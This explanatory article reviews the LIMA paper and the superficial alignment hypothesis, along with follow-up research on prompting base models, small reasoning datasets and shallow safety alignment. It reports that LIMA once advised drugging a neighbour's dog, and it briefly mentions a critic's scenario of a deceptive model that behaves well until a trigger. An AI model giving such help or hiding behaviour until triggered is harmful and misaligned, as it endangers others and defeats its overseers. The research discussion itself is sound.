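# Chunting Zhou, LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

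## What did LIMA claim, and how was the claim tested?

Chunting Zhou is a machine learning researcher whose own *Publications* list ranges from machine translation to efficient ways of adapting pretrained models to new tasks. In 2023, Zhou led an experiment at Meta AI that turned a language model into a chat assistant with only 1,000 training examples (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *LIMA*, 2023).

LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment". People who compared LIMA's answers with those of commercial products often liked LIMA's as well or better. The team took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis: a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in the first stage of training, and the later stages mostly teach it what an answer should look like. If that is right, developers can spend much less on the later stages, and those stages change a model less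 than they appear to.

### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. A model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. The result is a base model. When asked for the capital of France, it may produce four more quiz questions instead of an answer, because quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists.

Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts together with the responses they want and train the model further on those pairs. When the prompts are instructions, this is usually called instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has more steps. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest systems, and Manning's *Introduction*,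 the publisher's summary of the book's opening chapter, lists the steps. Developers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions. Then they train a second model, the reward model, on human judgements of which response is better. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. All this usually takes more computing, data and time than SFT alone, so a recipe that needed only a thousand good examples would save a great deal.

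### The wording of the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues claim both that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

In LIMA's claim about where knowledge comes from, the phrase "knowledge and capabilities" covers both stored facts, such as Palikir being the capital of Micronesia, and skills, such as planning a trip or debugging a program. We may learn little about skills from evidence about facts.

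Pretraining text includes encyclopaedia entries, sarcastic forum replies, exam answers and recipes, and a base model can continue any of them in the same style. A "subdistribution of formats" is the part of this range that suits a helpful assistant. According to the hypothesis, post-training selects that part and adds little else. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much counts as "format", and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that none of the key terms has a precise definition, so that supporters cite quite different kinds of evidence and critics exploit the vagueness.

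The experiment tested the corollary that if alignment only has to pick out a format, a rather small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues credit this idea to a 2021 paper, *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, in which Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of the language model T5 on 12 tasks, with between 32 and 2,048 examples each. Extra examples made almost no difference on trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory. Scores on one such test, TriviaQA, moved by less than two points across the whole range, while using a larger model roughly doubled them. But when the answer was in a supplied passage or a short list of options, a few hundred examples often let a model with 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) catch up with GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

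"Alignment" here means turning a text predictor into an assistant that does what its users ask. In AI safety the word usually means something more demanding, that a system has good aims and keeps to them even when somebody tries to make it misbehave. A commenter under *MetaAI*, a 2023 critique of the paper on the forum LessWrong, illustrated the difference. An assistant that answers 99.7% of prompts well is "99.7% aligned" in the first sense, but it will still fail about three times in every thousand, which is horrifying if one failure could be a catastrophe. The commenter would, however, gladly accept a 99.7% chance that a system will be safe on every input it ever gets. Nearly all of LIMA's evidence is about the first sense.

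### A thousand examples

By the paper's table of sources, 750 of the 1,000 examples came from online communities. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied 400, half of them on science and engineering. Another 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 were stories from r/WritingPrompts, a section of Reddit where people write fiction to order. The authors wrote 200 more themselves. The last 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks: the team picked 50 tasks, such as summarising or paraphrasing, took one example of each at random and lightly edited some of them. (The paper's introduction counts these 50 with the 200 as "manually" written, which makes the hand-written part look larger than it was.)

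The team selected examples mainly for quality and tone. They took highly rated questions and their top answers from Stack Exchange, then used an automatic filter to remove answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they used each article's title as the prompt and its body as the response, changing the opening words "This article" to "The following answer". They selected Reddit examples by hand because its users often vote for the wittiest reply over the most useful one.

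The authors wrote their own 200 examples in one consistent voice. Many responses acknowledge the question before answering it. Early trials suggested that this consistency improved the model, and the authors guessed that the opening acknowledgement helps it reason in steps. They also admit that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

The team trained LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples for 15 epochs, or passes through the whole set, in batches of 32. They added a special token to mark the end of each speaker's turn. Perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, got worse as training went on, which normally means the model is memorising its examples. Yet the answers got better, at least as graded by ChatGPT. So the team chose a version by hand from between the fifth and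 tenth epochs, by looking at answers to 50 prompts they had set aside. Their taste therefore shaped the final model through this choice as well as through the data. The chosen version had received between about 150 and 310 weight updates, very few compared with pretraining.

### The human study

The team collected 300 new prompts for the main test: 70 question titles from r/AskReddit and 230 prompts written by a second group of authors. LIMA gave one answer to each prompt, as did five other models, which the team sampled during April 2023. Crowd workers saw two answers at a time and said which was significantly better, or that neither was.

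| LIMA against | LIMA preferred | Neither | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The abstract presents these results more favorably to LIMA, reporting that its answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. The 43% combines the 18% of prompts on which raters preferred LIMA with the 25% on which they saw no significant difference. Raters preferred GPT-4 on the remaining 57%, about three times as often as they preferred LIMA. The 58% also includes ties, and raters preferred Bard more often than they preferred LIMA.

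The forum critique rightly emphasizes this. Its author re-estimated the results without ties, assuming that raters' preferences follow a bell curve and that a tie is a preference too weak to report. This gives LIMA estimated win rates of 29% against GPT-4, 45% against Bard and 54% against DaVinci003. Dropping the ties instead would lower the GPT-4 figure to 24%.

Pairs of human judges agreed 78 to 82% of the time on a shared set of 50 comparisons, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. That is decent agreement for a matter of taste. When GPT-4 did the judging, it agreed with the humans about as often, and it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. The prompts are a bigger concern than the judging. One group of authors wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, to keep the two sets separate, but they acknowledge in a footnote that there was "significant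 contact between the groups" and that their shared habits show in the data. When they looked closely at 50 test prompts, they found that 43 had a training example in a related format. LIMA had therefore been trained on prompts similar to many of those in the test, while its competitors had not been trained on prompts by the same circle of people.

Some of the comparisons also test the hypothesis better than others. The cleanest is with Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues made by fine-tuning the same LLaMa 65B on the 52,000 machine-generated examples of an earlier project called Alpaca. It lost clearly despite having 52 times the data, so careful examples beat a much larger set of machine-generated ones. Zhou and colleagues found the comparison with DaVinci003 most striking, because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. But DaVinci003 started from a different base model, so LIMA's win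 could reflect better pretraining as easily as the uselessness of RLHF. LIMA's lead was also only nine points, which falls a little short of conventional statistical significance if each of the 300 prompts counts as one independent vote, although the lead was 31 points with GPT-4 as the judge.

All of these models, including LIMA, have long been superseded, so the table is now useful as evidence about training rather than for choosing an assistant.

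The authors also graded LIMA on its own. They read 50 of its answers closely and rated 50% excellent and 38% acceptable, while 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine about a power company, they rated 45% of the answers excellent and 20% failures. The sample was small and the authors were grading their own model, but the results suggest that LIMA was doing more than copying the kinds of answer it had seen.

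### What the examples had to be like

Why would a thousand examples do so well? To find out, the team trained smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, on different sets of data. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) graded the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. (The small models were unstable with 1,000 examples, so these runs started at 2,000.)

Filtering for quality raised the Stack Exchange score from 3.33 to 3.83. Prompt diversity seemed to matter too, since wikiHow, whose articles are well written but whose prompts are all how-to questions, scored only 3.49. This second result is weaker because, as LIMA acknowledges, the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples 16-fold, from 2,000 to 32,000, did not measurably change the score.

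This plateau is probably the most quoted support for "less is more", and it depends heavily on the grader. Under its instructions, ChatGPT gives the top mark only to answers that explicitly use "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", and no level on the scale mentions whether the answer is true. Such a score will stop rising once a model has learned the layout, and could easily miss gains in accuracy or reasoning. The extra examples also all came from one website, so the plateau shows that adding more of the same kind of data is useless, but doesn't show this for more data in general.

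Adding a few training examples had large effects. At first LIMA was poor at following instructions about structure, such as a request for an article with certain named parts. Six examples with formatting constraints largely fixed this, and the model could then write a structured marketing plan although its fine-tuning data contained none. LIMA's 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and it lost track of 6 of 10 live conversations within three turns. After the team retrained the base model with 30 dialogues added, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Ten conversations are a small sample, but the change is too large to be chance. The hypothesis predicts this result, since a model that has already seen many conversations should need few examples to hold one.

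LIMA did less well on safety. Its training data included 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, and Zhou and her colleagues wrote full or partial refusals to them. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit. When one user described a plan to put something in a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep, LIMA suggested a drug and explained how to give it. Zhou and her colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can often produce a weak answer.

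This is the main objection of the critic on LessWrong, who argues that RLHF exists to make models safe and consistent. To the critic, a chatbot that is slightly more pleasant but abusive one time in ten is worse, regardless of the average vote. The team also never ran the 30 safety prompts on the other models, so the 80% can't be compared with anything. The team wrote most of the test prompts itself, and people learn little about how secure their own system is when they try to break it and fail.

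The critic went further and argued that fine-tuning on a few examples could never remove harmful behaviour, because a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger would fit all the examples too. A commenter replied that eliminating bad responses was never part of the hypothesis. That seems right, and the critic partly conceded it: the corollary is about tuning a model "sufficiently", and perhaps 80% was sufficient for the paper's purposes. The critic's argument does count against reading LIMA as a result about safety.

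### From the votes to the hypothesis

Suppose the measurements are all sound. It still takes a long step to get from them to a claim about where knowledge comes from.

A preference vote reflects tone, layout, completeness and accuracy together, and a crowd worker can check only some of these. Later studies found that a convincing style can win votes without better facts behind it. The critique's most practical complaint is that the paper reports no standard benchmarks, not even MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One commenter on the critique thought human judgement was better than most benchmarks, whose questions leak into training data. Another pointed out that the training people call alignment does not improve scores on tests like MMLU anyway. If so, the test was worth running, because equal MMLU scores for LLaMa 65B and LIMA would have been direct evidence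 that fine-tuning left the model's knowledge unchanged. The human study also left out the base model, so the votes don't measure how much of LIMA's performance a good prompt could have drawn out of LLaMa without tuning. Other researchers took up that question, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* lists well-designed prompts as later support for the hypothesis, along with fine-tuning on other small datasets.

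The small number of examples is still fairly strong evidence that the model already had the facts it used. A thousand examples cannot contain the information needed to answer 300 assorted questions well, so most of it must have been in the model before. The inference is weaker for skills. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples help on multiple-choice questions because a model can pick up a strategy, such as ruling out unlikely options, and apply it to other questions. If they are right, a small dataset can teach a new way of solving problems. Success with few examples then doesn't show whether the model already had the skill or learned it easily because it knew so much.

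The experiment also tested only one light form of alignment, while the hypothesis is about alignment in general. A thousand examples were enough to produce a likeable assistant, but the experiment did not test how much a million examples or a long course of reinforcement learning would add. GPT-4 and Claude had much heavier post-training and comfortably beat LIMA. They also had different base models, so the study does not show which stage of training gave them their lead.

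## Can a base model become an assistant with little or no tuning?

LIMA's human study did not include the untuned LLaMa 65B. Seven months later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with tuned ones in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They measured where a tuned model's word choices differ from its base model's, then tried to get the base model to match the tuned one using only a prompt.

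### Where a tuned model departs from its base

They call the difference "token distribution shift" and measure it by comparing a base model with its tuned version, such as Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat. The tuned model answers a query, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). At each position, the base model gets the same query plus the tuned model's answer so far, and ranks every token in its vocabulary by how probable it is to come next. If the tuned model's token ranks first, the position is unshifted. If it ranks second or third, the position is marginal, and anything lower is shifted.

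Across 1,000 queries, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were within the top three. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, and two other pairs of models had similarly low shares of shifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Here" (as in "Here are some"), "sorry", "cannot", and "Rem", the first piece of a closing "Remember".

In the paper's worked example, the answer, "Chihuahua", is at an unshifted position, as are most of the details about the dog's weight and length. Given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can write a fluent answer. The shift also shrinks as the answer goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of the tuned model's choice in the base model's predictions drops below 5, and by the end of an answer the base model often gives that choice a probability close to 1.

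Lin and colleagues take all this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. That seems mostly right for facts, because a base model that ranks "Chihuahua" first after a neutral opening had learned the answer before tuning.

The percentages are much weaker evidence about everything else, because the base model never continues from its own choices. At each step it is given a prefix that the tuned model wrote, which makes much of what follows easier to predict. The two models' first choices still differ at 22.3% of positions. On its own, the base model would have continued differently at those points, and the analysis doesn't follow those continuations. Some tokens also matter more than others. An average answer from Llama-2-7b-chat is about 250 words long, so it contains some 20 shifted tokens, and one "cannot" near the start is enough to turn an explanation into a refusal.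 In a mathematical solution, a single early token might determine the method.

The fading is also less complete than it sounds. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared whole probability distributions along 25 ready-made answers. Mistral-7B steered with a prompt differed from the plain base model for only the first few tokens, but after fine-tuning the difference never settled to zero. It was larger after 4,000 examples than after three.

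### An assistant made with a prompt

If tuning mostly changes a model's style, a prompt that supplies that style should have much the same effect. Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"). It uses in-context learning, with the same 1,011 tokens placed before every query and no change to the model's weights.

URIAL's prompt begins with a system prompt containing general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three sample questions with restyled answers. The first question asks for common types of renewable energy. The second has the model play a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The third comes from a user who wants to torture a friend over stolen money, and the sample answer expresses sympathy but declines to help. A plain reply to the energy question might be "Solar energy,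 wind energy" and so on. URIAL's version opens with a greeting and explains each item in a numbered list, a layout that Lin and colleagues modelled on ChatGPT's typical answers.

They graded models' answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary prompts on five qualities, including factuality and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200, which were hostile, for safety. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with ordinary examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its tuned version still scored higher, but the two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did. The table also gives results from MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

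| Base model | URIAL, Lin and colleagues' test | Tuned, same test | URIAL, MT-Bench | Tuned, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral-7b (v0.1) | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | – | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The wins on the first test are real but small, and the test does not separate good models well. GPT-4 scored about 4.80, only 0.06 above Llama-2-70b with URIAL, though few people who used both would have called them equals. A prompt modelled on ChatGPT's manner also has an advantage when OpenAI's models grade the answers. Human judgements agreed with the automatic ones 87.8% of the time, but people also like friendly answers with numbered lists, so this agreement does not rule out a bias toward style.

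Some fine-tuning does more than teach format, because it also makes the model less accurate. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7b with URIAL correctly gave the new one, while the tuned version denied that it had changed. Lin and colleagues also cite a case in which fine-tuning Llama-13b on machine-written instructions cut its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3.

### Harder tests

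The MT-Bench columns come from Zhao and colleagues, who took many of the URIAL figures from Lin and colleagues' code repository. The tuned model has the higher average in all nine pairs they list. On first turns alone, URIAL still leads for Llama-2-70b and Mistral-7b (v0.1), the same two models it won with before.

With URIAL, Llama-3-70B scores lower than the older Llama-2-70b, and GPT-4's base model scores about 2.5 points below the finished GPT-4. These results from newer models don't support Lin and colleagues' earlier conclusion that tuning matters less when the base model is strong. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the best examples differ from one base model to another, and that URIAL's examples happened to suit the models available when its designers picked them.

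Part of the gap comes from the prompt's format. With URIAL's prompt, which contains no follow-up questions, GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on first turns but only 5.04 on second turns. When Zhao and colleagues added two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. LIMA had the same weakness until Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to its training data.

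Some of the remaining gap looks like a difference in skill. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 4.35 on coding and 3.80 on mathematics, while the tuned version scored 7.85 and 7.35. The two were only about a point apart on science questions. This fits the caveat by Lin and colleagues in the original paper that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning. But the gap was just as wide on extraction, the task of pulling information out of a text.

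Other experiments by Zhao and colleagues support the hypothesis, at least for simple chat. Mistral-7B (v0.2) scored 6.61 on first turns without any examples, as long as it used greedy decoding and a repetition penalty. URIAL only raised this to 7.00. Removing the questions from URIAL's examples but keeping the answers barely changed the score (6.94 against 6.99), whereas pairing the questions with answers from unrelated categories lowered it to 4.13. The model seems to pick up a way of answering from the prompt.

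Adding examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30. Zhao and colleagues then used the same examples for fine-tuning. For Mistral, the two methods worked equally well on first turns with up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, the model learned more from fine-tuning than from prompting. Its first-turn answers kept improving, and its second-turn answers improved too, even though every example was a single exchange.

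Later work on prompting is more favorable to URIAL. *RIDE* (2025) reports that choosing and restyling the prompt's examples on clearer principles let base Mistral-7B (v0.1) beat its tuned version on three datasets, although URIAL had already done well on that pair. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that methods without training can match fine-tuning on safety and helpfulness while preserving more of the model's knowledge. So for single, pleasant answers to ordinary questions, a prompt closes most of the gap between a base model and a tuned one.

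### Reasoning from a thousand examples

The superficial alignment hypothesis is easier to support for chat than for mathematical reasoning, which most researchers had expected to need tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. In early 2025, two teams claimed that small datasets are enough for mathematical reasoning too.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, selected 1,000 hard, varied and cleanly formatted questions from a pool of 59,000. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote a long chain of reasoning for each. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The team also used a technique they called budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software suppresses the stop signal and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, also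 fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 800 examples (817 in their first version).

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none added | 16.5% or 26.7% | 79.4% or 84.0% |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | undisclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% |

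AIME is an American school competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The starting model has two scores because the two teams measured it differently. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points, so the gap between s1 and LIMO doesn't mean much. The gain over the starting model is far too large to be noise. Having seen the exam doesn't fully explain the gain either, because the code page for GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025) reports 44.6% on the 2025 exam, which had only just taken place.

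Muennighoff and colleagues explain their result much as Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's. They suggest that the model saw plenty of reasoning in pretraining and that the thousand examples "activate" it. They cite the superficial alignment hypothesis by name (Luke Zettlemoyer is an author of both papers, and Zhou is thanked in the acknowledgements). The best evidence for their reading is that, by their own grading, only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set are correct. A model that improves this much from examples that are wrong nearly half the time is probably learning to work at length and check itself, not learning mathematics.

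LIMO's selection method also suggests this, because it was close to choosing solutions for their style. The team scored candidate solutions by length and by how often they used words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore", and kept the top 800.

Critics usually object that Qwen2.5 had already seen an enormous amount of mathematics. Ye and colleagues tested this themselves by fine-tuning the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same size and architecture but weaker pretraining in mathematics and code, on LIMO's first dataset. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. This gap is consistent with the hypothesis that models acquire their capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. But it does count against the practical promise of small datasets, because eight hundred examples are enough only if someone else has already trained the model on the mathematics.

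A second problem is that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct isn't a base model. Alibaba had already post-trained it before either team used it, so the experiments can't show whether its ability to reason came from pretraining or from that later stage. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) nonetheless repeats the conclusion from s1 that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights". Earlier training also shaped the sample solutions. LIMO's came from reasoning models that included R1, which DeepSeek built with a long course of reinforcement learning. Once someone has found a good way of working, a small dataset can be enough to pass it on.

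In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Georgia Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved about 10% of the medium-level problems before fine-tuning and about 90% after fine-tuning on roughly 1,000 long solutions in R1's style. The branch of mathematics the solutions came from hardly mattered, and training on algebra alone did as well as training on geometry. This is a very clear case of learning a format, though the "format" here is a procedure for solving problems.

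On the hard level, however, models trained on small datasets scored about 25%. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of examples and levelled off near 65%, and only models that used reinforcement learning or outside tools went higher. Sun and colleagues blame unreliability over many steps. On a geometry problem that breaks down into four parts, LIMO solved each of the first three between 87.5% and 100% of the time, but the last only 25% of the time, and it got the whole problem right in one attempt out of eight. Given several attempts, the small-data models could solve as many problems as R1, so in some sense they had the ability, but they could not use it reliably. None of the models consistently solved problems at the hardest level.

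### Choosing the examples

LIMA encouraged researchers to look for better examples instead of more of them. Zhao and colleagues cite AlpaGasus, a 2023 project to train a better Alpaca on less data, as work that supports this approach, and they found further support for it in their own experiments. They compared SkillMix, a carefully built instruction dataset, with the larger, rougher Evol-Instruct. SkillMix gave clearly better results at every size they tried, both in prompts and in fine-tuning.

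There is weaker evidence that careful selection helps when the pool is already decent. In s1, a model trained on the chosen 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, and one trained on a random 1,000 from the same pool scored 36.7%, a difference of four problems. Sun and colleagues found that deliberately built small sets beat random ones by only about one percentage point. This may be because they drew from R1 solutions and had already removed the wrong ones, which left little to gain from further selection.

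The advantage of good fine-tuning data also seems to shrink as pretrained models improve. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports this pattern after comparing LIMO's examples with a lower-quality set on models of different strength, and Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gap between their two datasets on Llama-3.1-8B than on Mistral.

The best choice of examples also depends on the kind of training. LIMO kept hard problems, which a strong model solved only one to three times in 32 attempts. But *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) finds that difficult examples make models worse in preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

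Large datasets have since regained favor, at least for reasoning. Advocates of small datasets often cite s1, which did no better when trained on its full pool of 59,000 examples than on its selected 1,000, within the margin of error. But *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) increased its training set from 36,000 math and code examples to 2.2 million, and accuracy kept rising, whether the extra data were new problems or more solutions to old ones. One late increase alone raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.3% to 49.3%. A thousand examples can be enough for a good model, but probably not for the best one.

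### Safety in the first few words

Words like "sorry" and "cannot" are prominent among the tokens that Lin and colleagues found to shift with tuning, and the shift is largest near the start of an answer. Other researchers have found the same concentration in safety training. They call it shallow alignment, meaning that whether a model behaves safely depends mainly on the first few tokens of its answer. This finding concerns how a model responds to harmful requests, which is a much narrower question than whether it has good aims.

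Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical account. Let *p* be the probability, given the words so far, that the finished answer will be acceptable. In their formula, the effect of a small change to the model's next-token preferences is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). When the outcome is still open and *p* is 0.5, this factor is 0.25. Once a reply has begun with a clear refusal, *p* might be 0.99 and the factor falls to about 0.01, so changing the model's preferences for later words has little effect.

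(Huang and colleagues themselves point to another factor, the probability of reaching a particular prefix, which shrinks with every word. That is true of any one prefix. But the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to one, so this can't favour early positions by itself.)

A few examples in the prompt can make a base model's answers much safer, but the effect is fragile. Llama-2-7b scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety with a bare template and 4.97 with an eight-example version of URIAL, almost the same as the version trained with RLHF. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* reports that URIAL did poorly on a tougher set of adversarial prompts, because three examples don't generalise that far. Safety from training is more robust, but Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which later fine-tuning weakened it, sometimes with entirely harmless data.

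In their own experiments, after later training had worn away a model's safe behaviour, the model relearned it faster than it had first learned it. The same happened with a simpler trait, the sentiment of its answers. The first round of training had therefore left a change in the weights that no longer showed in the model's answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training changes a model only superficially.

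## Does post-training teach new skills, or bring out old ones?

Prompts and small datasets work best when models are judged on how pleasantly they answer ordinary questions. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with right answers to test whether post-training adds anything more. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples per task. Their benchmarks covered coding, instruction following, school mathematics (GSM8K) and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts.

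### Scores that keep rising

Accuracy (P) rose with the number of examples (D) as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the fitted formula is P = 19.47 × D^(1/7.66), which gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full training set of 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35.

The formula can't hold far outside the tested range, since the predicted score would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. The curve is also much flatter for some tasks. For the same model on coding, b is 23.43, so ten times the data improves the score by only about a tenth.

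To see what was improving, the team had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling.

The most damaging result for LIMA comes from comparing two versions of Llama-3-8B. The version trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored 14.7% on GSM8K, while the one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples scored 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it chose the LIMA version on 84.4% of problems and the mathematics version on 0.24%. A judge's choice can evidently depend so much on an answer's style that correctness has little effect. On multihop questions, however, the judge chose the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

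Raghavendra and colleagues overstate their case in places by restating the hypothesis in a stronger form that almost any improvement would refute. In their version, models learn their knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, but Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely". They also say the hypothesis predicts that a few examples "saturate" performance, while LIMA claimed only that a few could be sufficient.

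Their statistical argument is weak too. They report that total mistakes in mathematics correlate with reasoning errors, with an r² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). But the r² for format errors is nearly as high, at 0.93, and they compared only four levels of fine-tuning. The first correlation is also partly a product of their method, because they sorted only wrong answers, and most wrong answers to a mathematics problem contain a mistake in reasoning. Scores kept rising after the format errors had levelled off, which is better evidence. Even this doesn't settle where the skill came from. The team allows that a model may improve its reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively", and a benchmark score can't distinguish between these.

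### A hundred new facts

The team also tested knowledge directly. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote a direct question and a multihop question about each. For example, the direct question might be which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the multihop question might be who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a model they had already fine-tuned on multihop reasoning using only older facts.

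| | Base model, direct | Base model, multihop | Reasoning-tuned, direct | Reasoning-tuned, multihop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new facts supplied | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| After fine-tuning on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| With the event in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The authors conclude that reasoning training makes a model better at learning new knowledge. The table supports this less than it seems to, because the reasoning-tuned model started well ahead. Fine-tuning on the events raised its direct score by 49 points, compared with 57 for the base model. It had a clear advantage when the fact was given in the prompt, which raised its multihop score by 44 points and the base model's by 22. So the earlier training seems to have taught it to work with information more than to memorise it. Fine-tuning can add facts, but a hundred facts are very few next to what a model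 learns in pretraining, so this result is compatible with the hypothesis that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pretraining.

### What the last layer can do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) proposed a precise definition of "superficial", based on a model's structure, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score for each possible next token. The team trained only this final layer of Llama-2 to imitate the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-chat. They counted whatever the model gained this way as superficial, because the layers that relate one word to another had not changed.

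Changing the final layer was enough to remove all toxic and unsafe answers in the tests. It recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain on GSM8K and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. In one example, the modified model picked up the chat model's step-by-step layout but not its ability to do the arithmetic. It correctly worked out the cost of three kinds of pastry as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

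When the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's own examples, it did worse on the safety test, which measures only how a model responds to harmful requests. Its harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while the chat model scored 1, the best possible. The fine-tuned model had probably become more willing to answer every request, including harmful ones.

The final layer is an odd boundary between superficial and deep changes. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, it has about 131 million parameters, so a change there can carry a great deal of information. A small change to an earlier layer would carry much less but would count as deep.

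### Counting the bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues, measures the amount of information instead. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at performance δ, written C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

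C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a model's weights, θ. Without a pretrained model, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably have to be very long, because it would have to interpret English. A short program might be enough if it can use a pretrained model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small for many tasks of practical interest.

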